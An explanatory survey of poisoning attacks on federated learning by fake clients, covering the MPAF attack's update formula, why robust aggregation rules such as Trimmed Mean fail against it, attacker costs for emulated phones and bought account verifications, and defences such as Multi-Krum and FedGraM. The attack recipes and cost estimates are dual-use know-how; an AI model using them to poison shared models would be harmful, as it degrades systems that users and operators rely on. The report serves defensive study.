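# Fake clients in federated learning: poisoning attacks and client verification

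## Federated learning and the three kinds of malicious client

Federated learning trains a single machine learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server then combines the clients' changes. McMahan and colleagues introduced the term in 2016. Google uses the method to predict the next word in its Gboard phone keyboard, Apple to recognize speech in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank to predict credit risk.

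By design, the server never receives the raw data, so the operator cannot check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. Anyone who controls some of the clients can therefore carry out a poisoning attack, sending harmful changes that degrade or steer the shared model. The attacker might break into real participants' phones, but it is cheaper to register fake clients, which are emulated phones or simple scripts running on the attacker's own computer. Using fake clients is the federated form of the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many.

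### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical one. The server samples some clients from those that meet its conditions, which for a phone may include being idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients download the current global model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its local data, usually using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the model's error on small batches of examples. It then returns its update, which is its local parameters minus the global parameters it started from. The server aggregates the updates, possibly without waiting for slow clients, and uses the result to change the global model.

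Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, the paper that introduced the first poisoning attack built on fake clients, write the server's part as one equation:

w(t+1) = w(t) + η · A(g₁, …, gₙ)

Here w(t) is the list of the global model's parameters in round t, and gᵢ is the update from client i. A is the aggregation rule, the formula that combines n updates into one. The global learning rate η sets how far the server moves the model in response. Any list of numbers of the right length can serve as gᵢ, however the client produced it, and the server can't recompute gᵢ because it has no copy of the client's data.

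### Phones, institutions and uneven data

In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues give rough figures for a typical system: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 devices in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds. At least 5% of the devices in a round may drop out before it ends. The server has no client identifiers, and a given device will probably take part only once in a training task. In cross-silo federated learning, 2 to 100 organisations such as hospitals or banks train a model together, and the server can identify each one.

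Fake clients are mainly a problem in cross-device federated learning. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) present PoisonedFL, a fake-client attack. They acknowledge that it would be harder to carry out against silos, because institutions are often verified before they join.

The experiments on fake clients don't exactly match either setting. Cao and Gong simulate 1,000 genuine clients and Xie and colleagues 1,200, and the same clients take part repeatedly. When Xie and colleagues train on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the server selects a tenth of the clients in each of 6,000 rounds, so each client takes part about 600 times. A defence that keeps a record of each client therefore has far more data on each one than it would among a billion phones. The attacker also benefits, because some fake clients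 are selected in practically every round, so the attacker can track the global model throughout training.

Clients also differ in their data. Data is independent and identically distributed (IID) when each sample is drawn independently from the same distribution, and federated data is nearly always non-IID. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of hospitals that specialise in different diseases, phones that photograph cities or countryside, and sensors that store different numbers of readings. Such differences lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) compared the leading training algorithms on several kinds of uneven data and found that none did best in every case.

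Because data is spread unevenly across clients, honest updates differ, and an unusual update is only weak evidence of malice. Experimenters set the degree of unevenness with a parameter q. In a ten-class dataset, q = 0.1 means that every client draws on the same mix of classes, and q = 1 means that only a subset of the clients holds each class. The MPAF and PoisonedFL experiments on MNIST both use q = 0.5. Xie and colleagues found that older attacks do worse at low q, where genuine updates are more alike and a malicious one is harder to hide.

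### Fake, compromised and hybrid attackers

A genuine client is a real participant's device that holds real local data and follows the training protocol. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) places attackers on a spectrum according to what they have in place of genuine clients.

At one end, the attacker has only fake clients, which have no genuine data. The attacker controls them completely because, as Cao and Gong point out, Android emulators grant full administrative access and can run many instances on one machine. When the server selects a fake client, the attacker receives the current global model, as every selected participant does, but no other information, such as other clients' data and updates, the aggregation rule or the learning rate. The attacker can send back any update.

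Compromised clients are real participants' devices under hostile control. They are much harder to obtain than fake clients, but they hold real data, which the attacker can use to compute an honest update and then distort it. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) distinguish two degrees of control in *Back to the Drawing Board*. In model poisoning, attackers break into the device, read the global model and replace the update with numbers they choose. In data poisoning, they can only tamper with the stored data, and the device still computes the update itself. This limits the updates they can produce. For instance, the gradient of max(x, y) with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no tampering with the data can make it 50.

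A hybrid attacker compromises a few real devices and uses their data to equip many fake clients. Some older attacks need more knowledge than any of these attackers would have. When Xie and colleagues ran five of these older attacks for comparison, they gave the attacker the updates of every genuine client.

Researchers disagree about which attacker deserves attention. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep Sybils out. They argue that a provider that lets in millions of fake accounts should improve its attestation, the checks on what a device really is, before it deploys federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues accept this for Gboard and Siri but consider applications built on third-party code and models trained on social network users to be exposed. Cao and Gong argue that fake clients are a practical threat because emulators are easy to run, and their simulations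 begin with the fakes already inside the system. How much any fake-client result matters in practice therefore depends on how hard it is to get a fake client accepted, which the simulations leave out.

Attackers also differ in their aims. Untargeted poisoning, which includes MPAF and PoisonedFL, is meant to make the model wrong on most inputs, but the actual damage may be small. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a model that would reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78 to 82% under attack. A provider with no reliable benchmark for the task may take the lower figure for the best attainable. A backdoor preserves the model's ordinary performance but makes it give an output chosen by the attacker when an input has a particular feature, such as a striped background behind a car. Attacks on particular classes of input fall between these two types. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues cite an experiment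 by Fung and colleagues in which two Sybil clients caused the final model to classify 96.2% of the handwritten 1s in MNIST as 7s. Free-riders also send invented updates, but they want to obtain the trained model without doing the work rather than to damage it.

### Aggregation rules

The original aggregation rule, FedAvg, averages the clients' updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was the only rule in practical use, and Mozaffari and colleagues repeated this in 2024. A single malicious client can dominate the average. If four genuine clients propose to change a parameter by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and an attacker proposes 1,000, the average is about 200, while the median is still 0.2. Robust aggregation rules limit the effect of such extreme updates. Many papers call these rules Byzantine-robust, after a classic problem about unreliable participants in a network.

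| Rule | How the server combines the updates |
|---|---|
| FedAvg | Averages them, parameter by parameter |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each parameter separately |
| Trimmed Mean | Drops the k largest and k smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest |
| Multi-Krum | Repeatedly picks the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours, averages the picked updates and discards the others whole |
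| Norm clipping (Norm Bound) | Shrinks any update whose overall length, or norm, exceeds a limit M, so that g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/M), and then averages |
| FLTrust | Trains a model on a small clean dataset held by the server and gives each client a weight according to how similar its update is to the server's own |
| FLAME | Clusters the clients' local models by the angle between them (cosine similarity) and filters out clusters that look malicious |
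| FLCert | Divides the clients into groups, trains a separate global model with each group and lets the models vote on every prediction |

Detection methods such as FLDetector aim instead to identify malicious clients so that the server can remove them.

A defence against poisoning need not reduce accuracy much when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy with 1,000 clients for plain averaging, Trimmed Mean and norm clipping, 86.2% for Multi-Krum and 84.2% for Median. An ensemble of the same general type as FLCert reaches only 74.2%.

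In experiments, researchers often give these rules information that a real server would lack. Cao and Gong set k in Trimmed Mean to the exact number of fake clients in the round. Xie and colleagues set the clipping limit to the average norm of the genuine updates, which the server could compute only if it already knew which updates were genuine. An attack that succeeds under these conditions has therefore beaten a stronger defence than most operators could deploy.

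The mathematical guarantees for these rules are also limited. For most robust rules, a theorem limits how far a bounded number of malicious clients can move the model's parameters, but it relies on assumptions about the data that often fail in practice. Xie and colleagues note that even when the assumptions hold, a small change in the parameters can cause a large rise in errors. FLCert guarantees a minimum accuracy, but that minimum falls to zero with a moderate number of malicious clients, and attackers can easily add fake ones.

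### Secure aggregation

An update can leak information about the data behind it, so some systems prevent the server from reading individual updates at all. Secure aggregation is cryptography that lets the server learn only their sum. In a common construction, every pair of clients agrees on a secret list of random numbers, one for each parameter; one client adds the list to its update and the other subtracts it. With three clients and secret lists r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃, the server receives

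g₁ + r₁₂ + r₁₃, g₂ − r₁₂ + r₂₃, and g₃ − r₁₃ − r₂₃.

Each message looks like noise on its own, but when the messages are added together, the random numbers cancel and leave g₁ + g₂ + g₃. If a client drops out halfway, its partners' random numbers no longer cancel, and the protocol needs extra steps to remove them. Avent and colleagues mention a protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, already used in cross-device systems, that handles such dropouts but is more complex.

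FedAvg needs only the sum of the clients' updates, so it works well with secure aggregation. Robust rules that filter or weight individual updates are harder to combine with secure aggregation, which protects privacy by hiding those updates from the server. The server therefore cannot compute their median or notice that a fake client has sent an enormous one. Clients could clip their own updates before masking them, but an attacker would skip that step unless the server could demand proof of it.

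### Two ways of counting attackers

Papers on fake clients and papers on compromised clients calculate the percentage of malicious clients differently. Compromising a device turns a genuine client into a malicious one and leaves the total unchanged, so Shejwalkar and colleagues state the compromised clients as a percentage of all clients. Injecting fakes increases the total. Cao and Gong divide the number of fakes by the number of genuine clients, as do Xie and colleagues. This report calls that figure the "fake ratio" and uses "malicious share" for malicious clients as a percentage of all clients. If the fake ratio is r and there are no compromised clients, the malicious share is r / (1 + r).

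| Fake clients | Genuine clients | Fake ratio | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 100 (default in MPAF) | 1,000 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 240 (default in PoisonedFL) | 1,200 | 20% | 16.7% |
| 250 | 1,000 | 25% | 20% |

The difference is negligible at 1%, but at the higher settings it is large enough to mislead anyone who compares an attack from one paper with a defence from another.

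Under either measure, the number of malicious updates the server receives in a round also depends on how many clients it selects. Cao and Gong select every client by default, so all 100 fakes take part each time. Xie and colleagues select a tenth of their 1,440 clients, so an average round has 24 fakes among its 144 participants.

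## What fake clients cost and how many reach a training round

The harm fake clients can do depends on how many an attacker can afford to run and how often the server picks them. The MPAF and PoisonedFL simulations set both numbers in advance. In a real system, prices and entry checks limit the number of fakes. How many reach a training round also depends on phone owners' habits, because the server can choose only among devices that are free to train.

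### What emulation saves and what it leaves to pay

Cao and Gong argue that fake clients cost an attacker less than compromised ones. An attacker who takes over real phones must get past the anti-malware software on each one, or pay for devices that someone else has already infected, and must then avoid the phone's anomaly detection. An attacker who emulates phones owns the machine they run on, so they have no malware to hide and can ignore any alert. They can also run several clients on one computer.

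Google's own testing supports the technical part of this argument. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the production system that Google used for Gboard. Google's engineers checked every training task in an Android emulator before release and could simulate a large fleet of devices with cloud jobs, so the training program evidently runs without a phone.

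However, Cao and Gong don't give a price for a fake client, and their comparison covers little beyond the device. An attack on a live service may also need accounts, network addresses, bandwidth, upkeep over many rounds and a way to get past the enrolment checks.

Emulated phones are cheap only in small numbers. In 2019 Google restricted training to phones with a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory. Running fifty emulated phones at once with 2 GB each would take 100 GB of memory, and running 50,000 would take 100 TB. A script that imitates only the client's messages would need far less memory, but the server would have to accept it.

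Bandwidth matters less when the model is small. Gboard's next-word model in 2019 had about 1.4 million parameters, or 5.6 MB at four bytes each, and training took 3,000 rounds over five days. If 100 fake clients downloaded the model and returned a full-sized update in every round, they would move about 3.4 terabytes, an average of about 60 megabits per second. A fast home connection could carry that, but all the traffic would come from one network address, which an operator could easily notice.

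Fake clients take more work to maintain the longer training lasts. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's earlier system took 85 days to train an English keyboard model. Fakes would have to remain accepted throughout that time, even as the software changed. About once every three months, Bonawitz and colleagues encountered an incompatible change that they could fix automatically. Changes that needed complex workarounds were slightly less frequent. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect an attacker to need skilled engineers to update malicious code as the app changes and to decipher training tasks that change often. They were discussing hijacked phones, but the point applies equally to fakes.

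### Prices of accounts and phones

Measured prices exist for one item on the list, the text-message verification that online platforms require for a new account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) indexes what vendors charge for it on more than 500 platforms. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.26 in the United States. It was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo identification rules.

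Purchased verifications don't always work. The Cambridge researchers succeeded in verifying fake American Facebook accounts 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. If a buyer paid $0.26 per attempt with no refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 at the lower success rate and $0.29 at the higher one. Much of the difference comes from the type of phone number. Many platforms recognise and block virtual numbers, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. Some platforms also ban a network address after a failed registration, and vendors sell routing through mobile networks to disguise the traffic's origin.

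These prices matter only where a client needs an account. Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so instead of checking users' identities, Bonawitz and colleagues relied on Android's remote attestation, a signed statement that a device and its software are genuine. An attacker who can't get an emulator past attestation may have to buy real phones, which Shejwalkar and colleagues put at about $25 each, not counting the work of breaking into them. Mozaffari and colleagues compare attacks using a price of $1 for a hijacked device in a botnet, but they assumed that price rather than measuring it.

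| What the attacker buys | Price each | For 50 fakes | For 50,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification, UK average | $0.10 | $5 | $5,000 |
| Phone verification, US average | $0.26 | $13 | $13,000 |
| Phone verification, Japanese average | $4.93 | $247 | $246,500 |
| Cheap physical phone | about $25 | $1,250 | $1.25 million |

The totals are simple multiplication and ignore bulk discounts, failed attempts and any price rise a large order might cause. By these totals, a service that accepts any verified account is about a hundred times cheaper to flood, at American prices, than one that requires a physical phone.

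### From a thousand clients to a million

A fake ratio of 5% means 50 fake clients in a system with 1,000 genuine ones, and 50,000 in a system with a million. The attack experiments used 1,000 to 1,200 genuine clients, which is the small end of this range.

Cao and Gong use 100 fake clients by default, and Xie and colleagues use 240. To keep the same ratios of fake to genuine clients against a service with a million genuine clients, the attacks would need 100,000 and 200,000 fakes. Google's system had about ten million daily active devices in 2019, which would raise those numbers to one million and two million. An experiment with 100 fakes therefore gives little idea of what the same attack would cost against a large service.

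This multiplication assumes that a fake client is as likely as a genuine one to take part in a round. If genuine phones are often unavailable, the attacker needs far fewer fakes.

### Why always-on fakes count for more

Suppose that there are m fake clients and n genuine ones, and that the server picks at random among those available, as Google's did in 2019. Let a_f be the fraction of time for which a fake is available and a_g the fraction for a genuine client. The expected share of fakes in a round is then

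share = m·a_f / (m·a_f + n·a_g)

If a million genuine phones are each available 5% of the time and 5,000 fakes are always available, on average 50,000 genuine phones and all 5,000 fakes are waiting at any moment. Fakes are then about 9% of the waiting clients (5,000 / 55,000), although the fake ratio is only 0.5%. In Cao and Gong's default setting, the same share takes a fake ratio of 10% (100 fakes to 1,000 genuine clients), because the genuine clients are always available too. To match the 16.7% share in Xie and colleagues' default setting, the attacker would need 10,000 always-on fakes, rather than the 200,000 needed if the genuine phones were always available.

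The result depends heavily on the availability of genuine phones:

| Availability of genuine phones | Share of a round taken by 5,000 always-on fakes among a million genuine phones |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 9.1% |
| 2.5% | 16.7% |

Published measurements suggest that 5% is low but plausible. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (2026) uses a record of real phones in which roughly 10 to 22% are available at a time. The 5,000 fakes would make up 4.8% of a round at 10% availability and 2.2% at 22%. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) uses a different record, in which most phones are available, meaning charging and on Wi-Fi, less than 40% of the time. An operator's own rules can lower the figure further. *FLINT* (2023) found that only a subset of LinkedIn's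 users remained eligible once the company applied its criteria, which for a demanding model might include a battery charged above 80%.

The fakes' share of a round also changes over the day, which a single average doesn't show. Phones are more likely to be idle and charging at night, and Bonawitz and colleagues saw a fourfold difference between the lowest and highest numbers of participating devices over 24 hours in a mainly American population. If genuine availability moved between 2.5% and 10%, the same 5,000 fakes would make up 4.8% of a round at night and 16.7% during the day. An attacker wouldn't have to plan for this, because fakes that are always on are present when few genuine phones are available.

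Experience with Gboard confirms that the server favours devices that are often available, and shows that it also favours those available at unpopular times. In 38 days of training a Japanese model on Google's earlier system, Daly and colleagues counted 35.5 million devices that were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the other 27 million, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any, because of interruptions such as a phone coming off its charger.

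Interruptions are common because phones are often available only briefly. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) examined a week of records from 136,000 phone users and found that up to 70% stayed available for less than ten minutes. An emulated phone can stay available longer because it can always appear to be charging. It has no real training to do, so it can reply as soon as it has composed an update.

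Fake clients can also increase their share of the result by replying quickly. In the system that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the server typically selects 130% of the clients it needs, to allow for dropouts and slow devices, and ignores those that report too late. Suppose it needs 100 updates and selects 130 clients, of which 9.1%, or about 12, are fake. If all 12 reply in time and the round closes after 100 updates, their share of the result rises to nearly 12%.

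### Limits on repeat participation

A fake client that is always online loses much of its advantage if the server limits how often each client can contribute. In Google's earlier system, a device training the English Gboard model could contribute at most once every six days. Google set the limit for privacy, because a model reveals more about a person whose phone contributes often, but the limit would also restrict fake clients.

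The English model trained for 8,616 rounds with 6,500 devices in each, or about 56 million places over 85 days. A fake that contributed at every opportunity could fill at most 15 of them, so five thousand fakes could fill 75,000 places, about 0.13% of the total. To reach the 9.1% share in Cao and Gong's default setting, the attacker would need at least about 340,000 fakes. The simulations have no comparable limit on how often a fake can contribute.

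Even 0.13% amounts to nearly nine fake clients in an average round of 6,500 clients. They could ruin a plain average of the updates, but probably couldn't defeat a rule that limits the size of each update.

The calculation also assumes that fake clients obey the limit. Servers that train models on phones usually keep no client identifiers, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. Such a server can't tell whether a device contributed the day before, so the device's own software would have to keep count, and an attacker who wrote that software could ignore the count. Pace steering, Google's method of spreading out traffic, has the same weakness because it relies on devices to follow the reconnection times the server suggests. An anonymous system can therefore enforce such limits only if it verifies that clients run the genuine program or issues credentials that prevent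 repeat use without revealing who the user is.

Google has since put a different system into production for Gboard, in which constant availability gives a device no advantage. Each device encrypts its training data and uploads it once, and programs on the server, instead of the devices, compute the updates inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor whose contents the operator can't read. For a Japanese model, Daly and colleagues collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them equally often. Five thousand fakes with one upload each would make up less than 0.03% of that collection, and reaching a share of 9.1% would take almost 1.8 million. The fakes could also supply only invented data, so attacks such as MPAF and PoisonedFL, which depend on sending chosen updates to the server, would not work in their published form.

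### The dispute over realism

Shejwalkar and colleagues believe that attack papers assume far too many malicious clients. They think an attacker could fully control at most 0.01% of the clients in a production system, or tamper with the data of at most 0.1%, based on earlier surveys and discussions with practitioners. For an app with a billion installations, such as Gboard, that would still be 100,000 devices under full control or one million with tampered data. The 25% that some attack papers assume would be 250 million devices.

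Their reasons are mainly economic. An attacker would have to buy and break into phones, rent an undetected botnet or build a new one by compromising a popular app. The botnet would then have to evade anti-malware tools and Android's checks against abuse. Anyone who could manage this would have more profitable options, such as stealing login details, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at an app company might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably control the training server as well and wouldn't need to poison the model through clients.

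Within these limits, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that simple defences were enough. Norm clipping, Multi-Krum and Trimmed Mean each kept accuracy loss to 1 percentage point or less on all three datasets. When they raised the malicious share to 0.1% and continued the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds, Multi-Krum and Trimmed Mean were unaffected, and norm clipping lost less than 5% accuracy.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim that plain averaging is also highly robust has weaker support. When an attacker fully controls 0.01% of clients on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, accuracy falls from 83.4% to 73.4% according to the paper's introduction, but by about 2 points according to its results section. The argument also relies on small rounds. With 50 clients in a round and 0.01% of clients malicious, only about one round in 200 contains a malicious client. With the 6,500 clients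 per round that Gboard has used, nearly half would. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen attacks on plain averaging.

Cao and Gong reply that the low percentages don't hold for fake clients, because the attacker can raise the malicious share without breaking into anything. This answers the argument about the cost of infecting phones, but not the assumption that production systems already keep fake clients out. Neither side tests any system's entry checks. Each makes a different assumption about who gets in, so the two sets of experiments are compatible.

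An emulator stays on for as long as the attacker wants, while the owners of hijacked phones still decide when to charge them. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss dropouts as irrelevant to security because they affect honest and malicious clients equally, which is reasonable for hijacked phones but not for emulators. This difference in availability further supports Cao and Gong's case, though they don't mention it.

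Cao and Gong also object that security concerns the worst case. Even if malicious clients are rare, one could badly damage a model trained with plain averaging if the server selected it near the end of training. Shejwalkar and colleagues could miss this damage because they record the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, whereas Cao and Gong measure the final model. The highest accuracy is a fair measure if the operator saves earlier versions and can identify the best one, but not if the operator releases the last version.

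Google was already using attestation against non-genuine devices in 2019, so its next-word prediction is a poor example of a system that an attacker could fill with emulated phones from a laptop, though Xie and colleagues use it as one. The third-party services and social networks that Mozaffari and colleagues consider exposed are more plausible targets, as are the networks of cameras and routers they also discuss. In the Cambridge data, a verification on either Instagram or X costs $0.10 on average, which supports the case for social networks. An attacker needs more than accounts, however, since each fake client must also run or imitate the app that does the training.

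### Evidence of real attacks

Cao and Gong name no real incident in which fake clients poisoned a production model. Their evidence comes from simulations, as does that of Xie and colleagues and Mozaffari and colleagues. Bonawitz and colleagues, who operated a real system, mention that content farms could use uncompromised phones to steer a model, but only as a potential concern they had not addressed. The trade in account verifications shows that vendors can produce fake identities in bulk, but the University of Cambridge researchers link it to scams, inflated popularity and political influence campaigns, not to attacks on federated learning.

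A lack of public reports would be weak evidence of safety, because secure aggregation hides individual updates from the operator and a loss of a few percentage points can be mistaken for the model's natural limit. Severe damage would be easier to see. Google doesn't show users predictions from a model that is still in training, and it compares the finished model with the existing one in live experiments before a general release. An attack that reduced a keyboard model to random guessing would probably fail that comparison, so it would waste weeks of Google's training but not reach most users.

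## MPAF: pulling the global model towards a bad one

Older poisoning attacks distort honest updates, so an attacker who has only fake clients can't use these attacks. Cao and Gong designed MPAF (Model Poisoning Attack based on Fake clients) to need only the global model. The attacker picks one bad model at the start, and every fake client pulls the global model towards it in every round.

### The update each fake sends

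The attacker first chooses a base model, w′, which has the same architecture as the global model but low accuracy. A model with random parameters will do, since it performs about as well as guessing and needs no training. The attacker's objective is to bring the final global model as close as possible to w′:

minimise ‖w(T) − w′‖

Here T is the number of rounds, and the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. An exact solution would require the attacker to predict every honest update and know how the server combines them. Cao and Gong instead have each fake client aim straight at the base model in each round:

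g = λ(w′ − w(t))

The difference w′ − w(t) points from the current global model to the base model, and the scaling factor λ, one million by default, makes the update large. If a parameter is 0.4 in the global model and −0.1 in the base model, every selected fake client sends −500,000 for it.

The attacker chooses w′ and λ and receives w(t) from the server, so they can use the formula without training data or other clients' updates. The formula also omits the aggregation rule and the global learning rate η, and a large λ compensates for not knowing them.

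Under plain averaging, such a large λ makes the global model overshoot. If p is the fakes' share of the round and the honest updates are small enough to ignore, then

w(t+1) − w′ = (1 − ηλp) · (w(t) − w′)

The model lands exactly on w′ only if ηλp = 1. With η = 0.01, λ = 1,000,000 and 10 fakes among 1,010 clients, ηλp is about 99. The model therefore overshoots w′ and ends up 98 times as far away on the other side, and the next round multiplies the distance by 98 again. This ruins the model by driving it away from w′. A steady pull towards w′ better describes the attack under robust aggregation rules, which limit each step.

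### How Trimmed Mean goes wrong without admitting a fake

Suppose eight genuine clients propose the values 1 to 8 for one parameter, with an average of 4.5, and two fake clients each propose a million. The server knows that there are two fakes, so it trims the two highest and two lowest values. This removes both fake values, but also the genuine 1 and 2. The remaining values, 3 to 8, average 5.5, which is 1 higher than the genuine average even though no fake value was included.

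Median makes the same error here. The middle of the ten values lies between 5 and 6, which again gives 5.5 instead of 4.5.

The size of the error depends on how widely the honest values are spread. If the honest clients had all proposed values between 4.4 and 4.6, the result could not have left that range. Once the fake values lie outside the honest range, moving them further out does not change the result. This explains why Cao and Gong found that accuracy under Trimmed Mean fell as λ grew and then levelled off, with serious damage at any λ of at least 1.

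The error matters most late in training, when honest updates largely cancel out. If we subtract 4.5 from each honest value in the example, the values run from −3.5 to 3.5 and average zero. The parameter should then stay where it is, but Trimmed Mean still moves it by 1. MPAF can repeat this push round after round, although Xie and colleagues later objected that the push can reverse direction between rounds.

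### Two simpler attacks that cancel themselves out

Cao and Gong compare MPAF with two simpler attacks that need equally little knowledge. In the random attack, a fake client sends normally distributed noise multiplied by λ. In the history attack, it sends −λ(w(t) − w(t−1)), which is the latest global update reversed and scaled by λ. The latest update is a reasonable estimate of the direction of honest clients' next updates, since consecutive global updates are usually similar.

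Both attacks destroy a model trained with plain averaging but do little against Median or Trimmed Mean. Cao and Gong suspect that the fake updates point in different directions in different rounds, so they cancel out.

The eight-client example shows how this could happen. If the two fakes draw their noise separately, one may propose a million and the other minus a million. The server then trims both fakes along with the honest 1 and 8, and averages 2 to 7 to get 4.5. If both fakes fall on the same side, the result shifts by 1, but the next round is as likely to shift it back as to shift it further.

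The history attack can cancel its own effect in a similar way. In the late-training case, where the honest values average zero, suppose both fake clients propose a large negative number. Trimmed Mean then moves the parameter by −1. In the next round, the fake clients reverse that movement by proposing a large positive number, which moves the parameter back by +1.

### Why Multi-Krum rejects the same updates

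To find the updates with the closest neighbours, Multi-Krum gives each one a score. In a round with N clients, m of them malicious, the score is

s(i) = sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the N − m − 2 updates nearest to gᵢ

A low score means that the update is close to many others. With ten clients, two of them fake, each score covers six neighbours. Suppose both fakes propose 1,000 this time. Each fake is at distance zero from the other, but its other five neighbours have to be honest clients, and the nearest five proposed 4 to 8. The fake's score is therefore 4,940,190. The highest score among the honest clients is 91, for those that proposed 1 and 8.

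In general, a fake has only m − 1 identical partners, so its score must include N − 2m − 1 distant honest updates. The fakes can avoid this only if they make up nearly half of the round. A larger λ only makes them easier to reject. The attacker could reduce λ, but would have to guess how far because it has no honest updates for comparison.

Cao and Gong didn't test Multi-Krum. Mozaffari and colleagues did, using CIFAR-10 with 1,000 genuine clients and 112 fakes, a malicious share of 10%. They selected 25 clients in each of 2,000 rounds and recorded the highest accuracy the model reached:

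| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | Points lost to MPAF |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed Mean | 83.7% | 39.8 |
| Median | 76.1% | 27.0 |
| Norm clipping (limit 0.5) | 78.9% | 26.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.4% | 1.3 |

At a malicious share of 20%, Trimmed Mean lost 51.2 points and Multi-Krum lost 3.6. The server had the exact number of malicious clients in each round for both rules, so Trimmed Mean's failure was not due to trimming too little.

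The damage also varies with the task. On FEMNIST, Median lost only 2.5 points at a malicious share of 10% and 9.9 points at 30%.

### The original experiments

Cao and Gong tested MPAF on three datasets. MNIST contains images of digits and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, with 60,000 training images in each. Purchase contains 197,324 shopping records, each with 600 yes-or-no features, which the model sorts into 100 types of customer. They divided the images unevenly among the 1,000 genuine clients but divided the Purchase records evenly. They ran each attack 20 times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

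Under plain averaging, MPAF reduced the model to random guessing at a fake ratio of 1%, but so did the random and history attacks. With Trimmed Mean on Purchase, MPAF lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points at a fake ratio of 10%, while neither simpler attack lowered it by more than 4 points. At a fake ratio of 25%, MPAF lowered it by 49 points.

Selecting fewer clients in each round gave little protection. Cao and Gong lowered the fraction selected from 1 to 0.01 and lengthened training to match, up to 20,000 rounds for the image models. At 0.01, each round had about 11 of the 1,100 clients, one of them fake on average, and roughly two-thirds of rounds contained at least one fake. Accuracy under Trimmed Mean changed little. The protection that Shejwalkar and colleagues saw in small rounds disappears when one client in eleven is fake.

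### Norm clipping

Limiting the size of updates does not fully counter MPAF, even though the attack relies on very large ones. Cao and Gong tested this on Fashion-MNIST by clipping every update to a maximum norm M before applying Trimmed Mean, using a range of values for M. The model reached an accuracy of 0.85 without an attack or clipping, but at most 0.68 under MPAF, with M around 100. Tighter limits narrowed the gap between the attacked and unattacked models, but mainly by also shrinking honest updates and making the unattacked model worse.

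Clipping also becomes less useful as training goes on. Mozaffari and colleagues tracked the norms of updates on CIFAR-10 with a clipping limit of 0.5. Honest updates shrink as the model converges, and after about round 1,500 they were below the limit, while the server still clipped every fake update to exactly 0.5. If an honest update's norm had fallen to 0.1, for example, a fake update would count five times as much. Fake updates also all point in the same direction, whereas honest updates partly cancel out.

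A lower limit would reduce the fake clients' influence, but it would also make the model less accurate even without an attack. In the same experiments, the unattacked model reached 83.7% accuracy with a limit of 2.0 and 78.9% with a limit of 0.5.

### Defences tested in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests confirm that some defences stop MPAF in its published form. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *FedGraM*, tested 15 aggregation rules, including their own, with 500 clients, 10% of them malicious. CIFAR-100 and SVHN in the table are image sets of 100 kinds of object and of house numbers. The figures are the highest accuracy reached under MPAF with moderately uneven data:

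| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 28.5% | 20.6% | 3.8% |
| Norm clipping | 30.2% | 20.5% | 3.9% |
| FLTrust | 32.1% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| Trimmed Mean | 58.4% | 87.4% | 24.5% |
| FLAME | 71.0% | 93.3% | 42.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 72.2% | 93.0% | 41.0% |
| FedGraM | 73.4% | 93.5% | 44.9% |

FedGraM tests how well each client's model separates classes. The server keeps one example of every class and runs them all through each submitted model, stopping before the layers that make the final decision. A good model represents different classes differently. FedGraM calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of representations, arranges the results in a table called a Gram matrix, and uses the norm of that matrix as the model's score. With ten classes, the score is about 3.2 if the representations are all at right angles to one another and 10 if they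 are identical. The server discards the 30% of models with the highest scores and averages the rest.

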